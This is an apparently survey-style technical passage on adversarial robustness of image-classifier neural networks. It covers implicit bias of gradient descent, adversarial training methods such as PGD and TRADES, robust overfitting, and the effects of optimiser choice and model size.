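A large network can usually represent infinitely many functions that fit its training data, and standard training by gradient descent returns one of them. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to favour some of these functions even though the training objective does not explicitly favour them. Researchers often use implicit bias to explain why large networks do well on new data, but it can also steer training away from robust functions in the model class.

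### Margins in parameter space and in input space

The clearest results concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

N(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁ᵀx + b₁) + … + v_k·max(0, w_kᵀx + b_k)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Doubling every parameter multiplies N(x) by four and changes no label. It does lower the logistic loss once all training points are on the correct side, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, worked out which directions are possible under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If θ stands for all the parameters together, the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution of

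minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a network that meets them may not be the true minimum. The problem is equivalent to maximizing the smallest score yᵢN(xᵢ), called the margin in parameter space, for a given parameter length.

For a linear classifier wᵀx, a large margin of this kind means robustness to ℓ2 changes, because the smallest w puts the boundary as far from the points as possible. With a hidden layer, a large margin no longer guarantees robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with d points in d dimensions. If d = 10,000, each point has the value 100 in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others, and half of the points have the label +1.

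Three networks give each of these points a score of exactly 1 or −1. Vardi and colleagues compare the two that have one unit per point. The third is a simpler alternative with two units. Multiplying a unit's w and b by a factor and dividing its v by the same factor doesn't change the function, so the table uses the scaling with the smallest sum of squares.

| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Shortest ℓ2 change that brings a score to 0 |
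|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with b = −1 | 20,004 | 50 |
| One unit per point, with b = 0 | 200 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class | 2.8 | 1 |

The ranking by parameter length is the reverse of the ranking by robustness. In the first network, the constant −1 keeps each unit switched off until an input comes close to that unit's own point, so small changes in many coordinates have no effect. But this constant adds a lot to the parameter length because it counts at its full size, while the input vectors are so long that weights of only 0.01 are enough to produce a score of 1.

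### One change that flips every training point

Vardi and colleagues proved that the conflict is general when the training points are nearly orthogonal, all have length √d, and are few enough. A robust network exists for them. If no two points have an inner product above c·d in absolute value, a network with one unit per point withstands every ℓ2 change of length up to

(1 − c)/4 · √d

Each unit receives an input of 1 at its own point and at most −1 at the others. A change within the guaranteed radius moves each of these inputs by at most 1/2, so no unit switches on or off. For d = 10,000 and c near 0, the points have length 100 and the radius is close to 25.

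Gradient flow does not find this network. Every network that meets the KKT conditions is vulnerable to a single change

z = η · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_mx_m)

where m is the number of training points and η is a small positive number. Subtracting z flips every point labelled +1, and adding it flips every point labelled −1. The argument for a positive point runs as follows:

1. The KKT conditions force each unit's weights to be a combination of training points, w_j = v_j · Σ λᵢⱼ yᵢxᵢ, in which no λᵢⱼ is negative.
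2. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, the sum in z has a positive inner product with every yᵢxᵢ. Subtracting z therefore cannot raise the input to a unit with positive v_j or lower the input to a unit with negative v_j.
3. Some units with negative v_j may be switched off at the point. There is a limit on how far below zero their inputs can be, and the first part of z lifts them all to zero.
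4. The rest of z raises the combined output of these units by at least 2. Every training point has a score of exactly 1 or −1 under the theorem's assumptions, so the score drops from 1 to −1 or lower.

The change is short because it spreads over m almost perpendicular directions. Each direction needs a contribution of about 1/m, and the total length is proportional to √(d/m), provided that neither class is too small. For exactly orthogonal points with d = 10,000, the theorem allows up to 3,333 points, which makes √(d/m) about 1.7. With a million dimensions and 333,333 points, √(d/m) is still about 1.7, although the inputs have length 1,000 and the robust network's radius is 250. The proof multiplies √(d/m) by a constant that does not depend on d or m.

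As long as training fits all the points, the change z depends only on the training data, not on the network's width or starting weights. The same z therefore fools every member of an ensemble of such networks trained on the same points.

The theorem limits the number of points to roughly d/3 divided by the largest inner product between any two of them. Random points in 10,000 dimensions have inner products of around 100, and some pairs reach 250 even in a small sample, so the theorem covers only about a dozen points. √(d/m) is then about 29, which is no smaller than the robust radius of 25, so for random data the theorem is informative only in much higher dimensions. An extension allows datasets of any size if few enough points have the minimum score of 1, but nobody can tell in advance whether a dataset will meet this condition.

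Experiments with random points and random labels suggest that the effect extends well beyond the theorem. Vardi and colleagues used up to 1,000 dimensions and up to d^1.5 points, or about 32,000 at the largest dimension. In every setting, a single change much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all points whose scores were within 10% of the minimum, which included at least 92% of the points. With as many points as dimensions, varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the length required. However, Vardi and colleagues trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which takes a steadily rising learning rate and goes far beyond ordinary practice.

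### Accurate but fragile on clustered data

Random labels give a network no pattern to generalise. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single points with k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. If the sample contains somewhat more than k examples and gradient flow reaches a small enough loss, the selected network classifies new points accurately, however wide it is. But small changes to those points can change its classification, although another network of the same kind withstands changes of order √d. The extra parameters that the universal law of robustness requires can make a robust function possible, but they do not make gradient flow select it.

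This replaces the limit on the number of training points with a limit on the number of clusters. With d = 10,000 and exactly orthogonal centres, the assumptions allow 26 clusters if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, and none if the standard deviation is 1.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar setting with orthogonal cluster centres. It proved that gradient descent from small starting weights makes each hidden unit learn roughly the average of all the cluster centres in one class. The trained network adds up the evidence for each class without identifying which cluster an input belongs to.

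Suppose there are 100 centres of length 1, half of them in each class. An input at a positive centre has a score of 1. The attacker moves it by 0.01 away from each of the 50 positive centres and by 0.01 towards each of the 50 negative ones. The positive total falls from 1 to 0.5, the negative total rises from 0 to 0.5, and the score drops to 0. The whole change has length 0.1, so the input is still very close to its own centre. A classifier that assigned each input to its nearest centre would withstand any change shorter than 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

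With k clusters, the averaged network has a radius of 1/√k times the length of the centres. For the 26 clusters above, that is about 20, compared with a best possible radius of 71. This gap is moderate, and it widens only as the number of clusters grows.

The proposed remedy is to train on finer labels. If the network has to predict the cluster rather than just the class, each feature needs its own representation. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that the resulting two-class classifier has a radius of the optimal order, √d. Small contributions from many clusters no longer add up, because a single wrong cluster has to score highest. They also report that finer labels made networks more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. However, the method requires someone to know the relevant subclasses and label them.

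### Changing the activation function

A change to the hidden units can have the same effect without new labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced each ReLU output with

v · max(0, wᵀx)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w. A unit that averages 50 orthogonal centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, so with p = 3 its response is 50 times weaker than an ordinary ReLU unit's. A unit that points at one centre responds to it at full strength. This favours aligning units with individual centres during training.

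In the example with 100 centres, the attack of length 0.1 reduces the averaged network's score to 0. With one cubed unit per centre, the score falls only from 1 to 0.97, because cubing shrinks each small contribution from 0.01 to 0.000001. Min and Vidal proved that such a network withstands changes of nearly 0.71 when the noise is small and the dimension is high. The class still contains fragile networks with averaged weights, so the benefit depends on which network training selects.

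In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient flow finds the averaged network with ReLU units and the separated one with polynomial ReLU units when p is at least 3. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the ReLU part in their own setting. Min and Vidal (2025) then proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that, with polynomial ReLU units, gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, without training on adversarial examples. These theorems assume data that are nearly ideal for the method, because every useful direction is perpendicular to every other. Photographs may not have this property.

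### How long the bias takes to act

Results about gradient flow describe a limit that real training may never get close to. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a case in which the limit is robust. A network with two ReLU units is trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Ordinary gradient descent converges to it, but after t steps the boundary's distance from 0 has shrunk only in proportion to 1/ln(t).

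After the early stages of training, the boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln(t) because the gradients shrink as the fit improves, so the boundary approaches its best position very slowly. In simulations with a standard random start, more than a tenth of the successful runs had a numerator of at least 1. For those runs, coming within 0.01 of the best boundary requires a denominator of at least 100, which takes more than 10⁴³ steps at the simulations' step size of 0.05.

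Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, and it is for the last one percent of the margin. But a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 10 give 90% of the best possible margin, which takes at most a few hundred thousand steps. Their bound for a finite number of steps is weaker still, because the shortfall it guarantees never exceeds about 2.4%. The example therefore gives more reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the limit of training than to doubt the trained network's robustness.

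Slow convergence also weakens the negative results. If training stops early, the network may be far from satisfying the KKT conditions that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues rely on. Li, Pan and colleagues avoid this objection by following gradient descent over a finite number of steps, and find that averaging already happens within those steps.

### Non-robust features

In the cluster examples, each feature is robust, but the network combines them in a way that is not. Andrew Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that many useful features of real images are themselves fragile. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the label but can be reversed by an attacker with a small change, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Standard training can be expected to use such patterns because they lower the loss.

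Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this network assigns it to a chosen wrong class.
3. Label the altered image with the wrong class. To a person, a picture of a dog now carries the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unmodified images with correct labels.

The second network learned to classify unmodified images, although every label in its training set looked wrong. When the wrong classes are chosen at random, only the small alterations connect the images to their labels. The alterations in images labeled "cat" must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cat images. If they had only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, the second would have learned nothing about cats from them.

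Finer labels can stop a network from merging its features, but they may not help against this kind of fragility, because a fragile pattern that predicts "cat" may predict "Siamese cat" just as well.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition within the network. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features, and the network can suppress the slight interference among them. An attacker can activate many features at once so that the interference adds up.

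The main test used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. If all 100 features have directions of equal length, the root-mean-square overlap between pairs is at least 0.2. An attacker can then raise the reconstruction of one feature by 1, without changing that feature, by spreading a change of length 0.5 over the other 99. With 100 hidden units, the directions would not need to overlap.

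Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rarely features occur together. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The main exception was a stage where features form pairs in exactly opposite directions, at which vulnerability dipped. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in these networks, and Gorton and Lewis say the two effects establish "bidirectional causality".

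The evidence for ResNet18, an image classifier, is indirect because nobody can yet control its superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity with a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while one-step FGSM attacks raised it only to 128. Both findings could have other explanations. Activity that varies in fewer directions is easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may need more features to describe unusual ones.

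Superposition cannot be the whole explanation. In the width experiments of Vardi and colleagues, the widest networks had 8,000 hidden units to fit at most 1,000 points. That is enough for a separate unit for every point, yet these networks were just as fragile as the narrow ones, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause their fragility.

The account also only partly explains the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack consists of interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. That explains why the alterations contain real features, but not why the features that happen to interfere with "cat" in one network should help another recognise real cats. The non-robust features account fits this result more directly.

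### Fitting wrong labels

Another possible cause is mislabeled training data. A network that fits every label also fits the wrong ones, and each wrong label creates a region of mistakes, perhaps a tiny one, that an attacker can look for.

*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proved that, with enough data, fitting randomly flipped labels makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial changes. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs, and let η be the share of flipped labels. With somewhat more than 8N/η training points, any classifier that fits them all has a robust risk of at least 1/4 against changes of size ρ. This is because enough of the balls then contain a mislabelled training point, and every input in such a ball is within ρ of that point.

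The difficulty is that N must be very large. For MNIST at ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, whereas experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. For points spread evenly over a sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still have a robust risk close to zero when d is large. At d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10¹³ labels.

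Wrong labels alone do not force networks to be fragile at realistic sample sizes. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the model class and the training algorithm must amplify the damage by producing functions that spread each error over a larger region than necessary. Their experiments also indicate that human labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random label flips. The networks studied by Frei and colleagues become fragile even when trained on clustered data with correct labels.

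### The choice of optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive methods such as Adam rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters with small gradients move almost as fast as the others. The two methods therefore have different implicit biases. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the solution with the smallest ‖w‖₂, while Adam minimises the largest weight.

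A small example shows how the choice of optimizer can affect robustness. Suppose every input is x or −x, depending on its label, where x has one strong coordinate of 1 and 900 weak ones of 0.01. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to x, and Adam makes them all equal. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.11 for gradient descent and 0.011 for Adam. In ℓ2, the distances are 1.04 and 0.33. Adam gives each weak coordinate as much weight as the strong one, and an attacker can change all of them together. Gradient descent is not ideal in ℓ∞ either, since a classifier that used only the strong coordinate would have a distance of 1.

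*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves a similar result for another constructed problem, in which the SGD solution is more robust under both norms. On real data, *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that SGD and adaptive methods reach almost the same ordinary accuracy, but SGD produces much more robust networks.

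*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. In its two-dimensional problem, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. Gradient descent uses one coordinate and draws a straight boundary, while a simplified version of Adam uses both coordinates and comes closer to the best possible boundary. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks with misleading cues, such as a coloured patch that matches the digit during training but not during testing.

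These tests measured accuracy on shifted data, not under attack. Using more features helps on shifted data, because a network that relies on a single cue fails when that cue stops being reliable. An attacker with a fixed budget per pixel, however, can exploit additional weak features. But in feature averaging, plain gradient descent is the method that spreads its reliance over many directions. The safer optimiser therefore depends on the data and the attacker's norm, and the evidence from real images so far favours SGD.

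## How far does adversarial training change which function is selected?

In the toy problem, standard training did not favor the robust strip over the line x₂ = 0.5. Adversarial training favors the strip because it measures loss on attacked inputs, where only the line makes errors. It rules out functions that are fragile at the training points, but usually leaves many others.

### The objective and the algorithm

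For n training examples and perturbations δ of size at most ε, adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. The version by Mądry and colleagues alternates between the two:

1. Take a random batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD against the current network for each example, from a random point in its perturbation set.
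3. Keep the correct labels and compute the gradient of the average loss on the perturbed examples with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, and start again with a new batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 each. Each step needs its own gradient, so a weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

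Step 3 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maxima, but ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on attacked training images still fell steadily. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points, and the final losses for each image were very similar. PGD therefore seems to find perturbations about as bad as any that gradient-based attacks can find, although rare worse ones may exist.

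### The exact form for logistic regression

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a formula, because an ℓ∞ attacker can lower y(wᵀx + b) by at most ε‖w‖₁. The largest possible logistic loss is therefore

ln( 1 + exp( −y(wᵀx + b) + ε‖w‖₁ ) )

Training can minimise this without running an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form in 2014, but their printed formula has the correct sign only for y = +1.

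The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But ‖w‖₁ is inside the logistic function, so it matters less for examples far from the boundary. If ε‖w‖₁ = 2, it raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 for an example with y(wᵀx + b) = 1, but by only 0.002 for one with y(wᵀx + b) = 8. Weight decay adds the same amount in both cases. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, even a small weight decay of 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

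### Training against a single-step attack

Deep networks have no such formula for the inner maximisation, so Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM instead and weighted the losses on unmodified and attacked digits equally. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the direction of the changes mattered as well as their size. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unmodified digits.

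FGSM was both the training attack and the test attack, so the 17.9% does not measure how the network would do against a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that for large ε, networks trained against FGSM had no robustness to PGD at all. FGSM produces a narrow range of changes, and a network can learn to handle those without becoming robust to others. For small ε, the loss is often nearly linear within the perturbation set, so FGSM and PGD find similar points and training against FGSM can work.

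The failure can also appear suddenly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops from its peak to nearly 0% during single-step training. Researchers still work on single-step methods because they need much less compute than PGD training.

### Why the optimiser still matters

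Even a perfect inner maximisation leaves a choice among functions that withstand every attack on the training points. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out which one several training methods select in the linear case. They assumed that some linear classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change of size ε to the training points, and that training takes infinitely small steps on an exponential loss. The weights then converge in direction to a solution of

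minimise ‖w‖ subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training point i

The norm to be minimised depends on the optimiser. It is ‖w‖₂ for gradient descent and ‖w‖₁ for coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step.

In the earlier example, every input is x or −x, and x has one strong coordinate of 1 and 900 weak ones of 0.01. With a training ε of 0.005, an attacker can reduce the strong coordinate to 0.995 and each weak one to 0.005. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to these reduced values, while coordinate descent uses only the strong coordinate. Both classifiers are correct on every perturbed training point, but the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary is 0.19 with gradient descent, up from 0.11 under standard training, and 1 with coordinate descent. Once the training ε reaches 0.01, the attacker can cancel the weak coordinates, and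 gradient descent ignores them too.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that tested new inputs at the training ε. In one setting, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well under standard training, but under adversarial training with scarce data, coordinate descent's robust generalisation was more than 20 percentage points better. Coordinate descent had no advantage when the labels depended on many coordinates but most coordinates of each input were zero. At the largest ε that a linear classifier can withstand on the training set, both methods select the same direction.

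The architecture can change which function training selects, even if the class of functions stays the same. Suppose we write each weight of a linear classifier as wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ² and use gradient descent to adjust a and b. The classifier can still represent every linear function, but gradient descent now favours a small sum of squares of a and b. The smallest aᵢ² + bᵢ² that produces a weight wᵢ is |wᵢ|, so minimising the sum of squares minimises ‖w‖₁, as coordinate descent does. The proof shows only that training reaches a point meeting the first-order conditions for this minimum, but in simulations the method performed much like coordinate descent.

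For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s at ε = 0.2, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training digits, but sign descent's robust accuracy on test digits was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. Under standard training, the difference was small. For convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and the gap grew with larger ε and fewer training examples. The choice of optimiser therefore matters, but we can't tell from these results which one to use for a new architecture.

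### Large training steps

In practice, training uses steps of finite size. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that, for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same direction as with tiny steps. Earlier proofs needed steps that shrink exponentially with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

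However, convergence is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the final direction is at most of order ln(ln t)/ln t. In one example with two training points, the distance approaches ln(ln t)/ln t itself, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Practical training stops long before it converges, so the step size may still affect which function it returns.

The loss can also still rise occasionally, however long training lasts. The attacker can cancel any coordinate smaller than ε, so the best weight for that coordinate is often zero, but a gradient step of fixed size can repeatedly push the weight past zero. These overshoots add up across many coordinates. For any number of steps, Feng and Paudice constructed a dataset on which the final loss stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. For 1,000 steps, their construction needs an input with about 16 trillion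 coordinates, so it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. On any one dataset, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

They also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. With a step size of s, standard training usually raises sharpness to about 2/s and keeps it there. Under adversarial training, sharpness rose and then gradually fell. This suggests adversarial training moves gradient descent to flatter regions of the loss, but it does not show that the resulting networks are more robust on new images.

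### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust test accuracy, whereas longer standard training usually does not harm test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets.

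| Dataset | Attack | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

These PGD figures are upper estimates. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline and lowered the peak. Rice and colleagues found overfitting in networks of every width they tried, although wider ones generally ended up more robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger ε and relatively mild at ε = 2/255.

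Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that ordinary accuracy keeps improving on both training and test images while robust test accuracy falls, so tracking ordinary accuracy does not reveal the decline.

A network that fits every attacked training point can still generalise well. Shi presents a 2024 proof of this in *Can we avoid robust overfitting in adversarial training?* The proof starts with a network that generalises well and adds a small box around each training point, inside which the output matches the training label, even if the label is wrong. An attacker can exploit a box only from inputs inside a cube of side about 4ε around the training point. With n training points in d dimensions, these cubes have a total volume of about n(4ε)^d, which is about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴ for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

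The proof assumes well-separated classes, a small ε and spread-out inputs. Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space, so the share of photographs affected could be far larger than this volume. The proof also shows only that such a network exists, and training may select a different one that fits the attacked training points equally well.

Researchers have not agreed on the cause. Proposed explanations include noisy labels, sharp regions of the loss, and memorisation of examples that are hard to classify robustly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) changes the objective of the training attack. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50. The usual cross-entropy loss is higher for the first (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second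 causes a misclassification. The new attack selects the perturbation that puts a wrong class furthest ahead of the correct one, and training then minimises the usual loss on the perturbed example.

The paper reports that this eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments. However, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

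### Stopping early and averaging weights

The simplest remedy is to save the network regularly during training and keep the version that does best under attack on held-out images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, after noticing that the error on unmodified validation digits had levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to select a ResNet-18 with 53.1% robust test accuracy. Choosing by test results instead gave 53.3%, so a small validation set was enough.

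They compared this with other remedies for the same network:

| Method | Best version | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 weight decay | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Stronger ℓ2 weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of them reached 53.1% at the end of training. Only the extra images clearly improved the best version.

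Weight averaging keeps a running average θ′ of the weights and uses it for predictions. After each training step,

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

where τ is usually close to 1. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), averaging raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept it high for about 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, which makes the exact stopping point less important.

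But averaging does not stop the later decline in robust accuracy. With τ = 0.999 and Rebuffi and colleagues' batches of 512 images, weights from 50 epochs earlier count less than 1% as much as the latest ones, so weights from the most robust period gradually drop out of the average. According to *MEAT* (2024), robust accuracy then falls as quickly as it does without averaging. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that averaging does not prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step training either.

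Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging works best when robust accuracy holds steady during training. They kept it steady with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.06 percentage points over ordinary random cropping. Their best network reached 60.07% at ε = 8/255 without extra images. They suggest that averaging combines versions of the network that are equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. Earlier studies may have found almost no benefit from similar image changes because they didn't use averaging.

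### Extra real and generated images

Rice and colleagues' comparison included adversarial training with 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier rather than by people. Together with early stopping, the extra images raised robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%, a much larger gain than any change to the regularisation produced. Robust accuracy still varied widely near the end of training, so choosing a good checkpoint remained important. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments with a larger network, adding 500,000 such images eliminated robust overfitting, and weight averaging raised robust accuracy further.

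A generative model can supply extra training images when no suitable collection exists. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robust accuracy on standard benchmarks had stagnated and that further progress relied mainly on extreme amounts of synthetic data. Extra images help select a better function because the network must withstand attacks at many more points. Training still needs a strong attack, and wrong labels or unrealistic images could cause the network to learn the wrong boundary.

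### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust risk into two parts:

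robust risk = ordinary risk + boundary risk

Boundary risk is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Twenty-step PGD lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 41.5 percentage points, so its boundary risk was at least about 41.5%. Most of its errors under attack were on images it classified correctly when they were not attacked.

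Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For two classes, with score f(x) and label y = ±1, it minimises the average of

φ( y·f(x) ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ )

Here x′ is any allowed perturbation of x, and φ is a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its argument is negative. The φ(y·f(x)) term rewards correct predictions on unmodified inputs. The maximum term rewards predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct. A smaller λ gives more weight to stability.

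In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no ordinary errors but has a robust risk of 1, because a perturbation can move any input into a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label has ordinary and robust risks of 1/2. TRADES tends towards the accurate classifier as λ grows and towards the constant one as λ approaches 0.

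The stripes touch, so accuracy and robustness have to conflict there. On CIFAR-10, the measured gaps between image classes suggest that most of the loss of accuracy comes instead from limited data and from the functions that training selects. For tasks with more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the stability term as a KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities change. It also trains on unlabelled images, using labels predicted by a standard network, to reduce the loss of accuracy.

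Early stopping accounts for much of the robustness that researchers credited to TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The original paper reported 56.6% from an earlier stage of training. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack, and a similar stopping point. TRADES still offers direct control over the balance between accuracy and stability.

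### Attacks not used in training

Adversarial training targets one perturbation set, and robustness may not extend beyond it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood most attacks up to its training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. They also reported that it resisted ℓ2 changes well, based on PGD attacks. A later version of their figure, reproduced by Shi, adds a gradient-free attack and indicates that PGD had greatly overestimated this robustness. The suggested reason is gradient masking, because the network had learned filters that round pixel values.

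One response is to combine networks trained against different attacks. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages their weights into a single network, called a model soup. For example, a soup could take 60% of each weight from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 40% from one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Changing these proportions changes the soup's robustness to each attack without further training. A few examples of a new attack are enough to choose the proportions, so the defence can be adapted faster, but only after someone has seen that attack. According to the paper, making a single network robust to many types of change at once remains difficult.

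## Are larger models more robust in practice?

The law linking parameters to smoothness suggests that a small network may be unable to represent any robust function. A larger network may be able to represent one, but training still has to find it. The simplest way to test whether size helps is to change the network's size while keeping the data and training method the same.

### The first capacity experiment

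In 2017, Mądry and colleagues varied the size of an MNIST network. The smallest version had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, or about 13,000 weights. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters in each layer and the number of hidden units. Four doublings give 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, or about 3.2 million weights.

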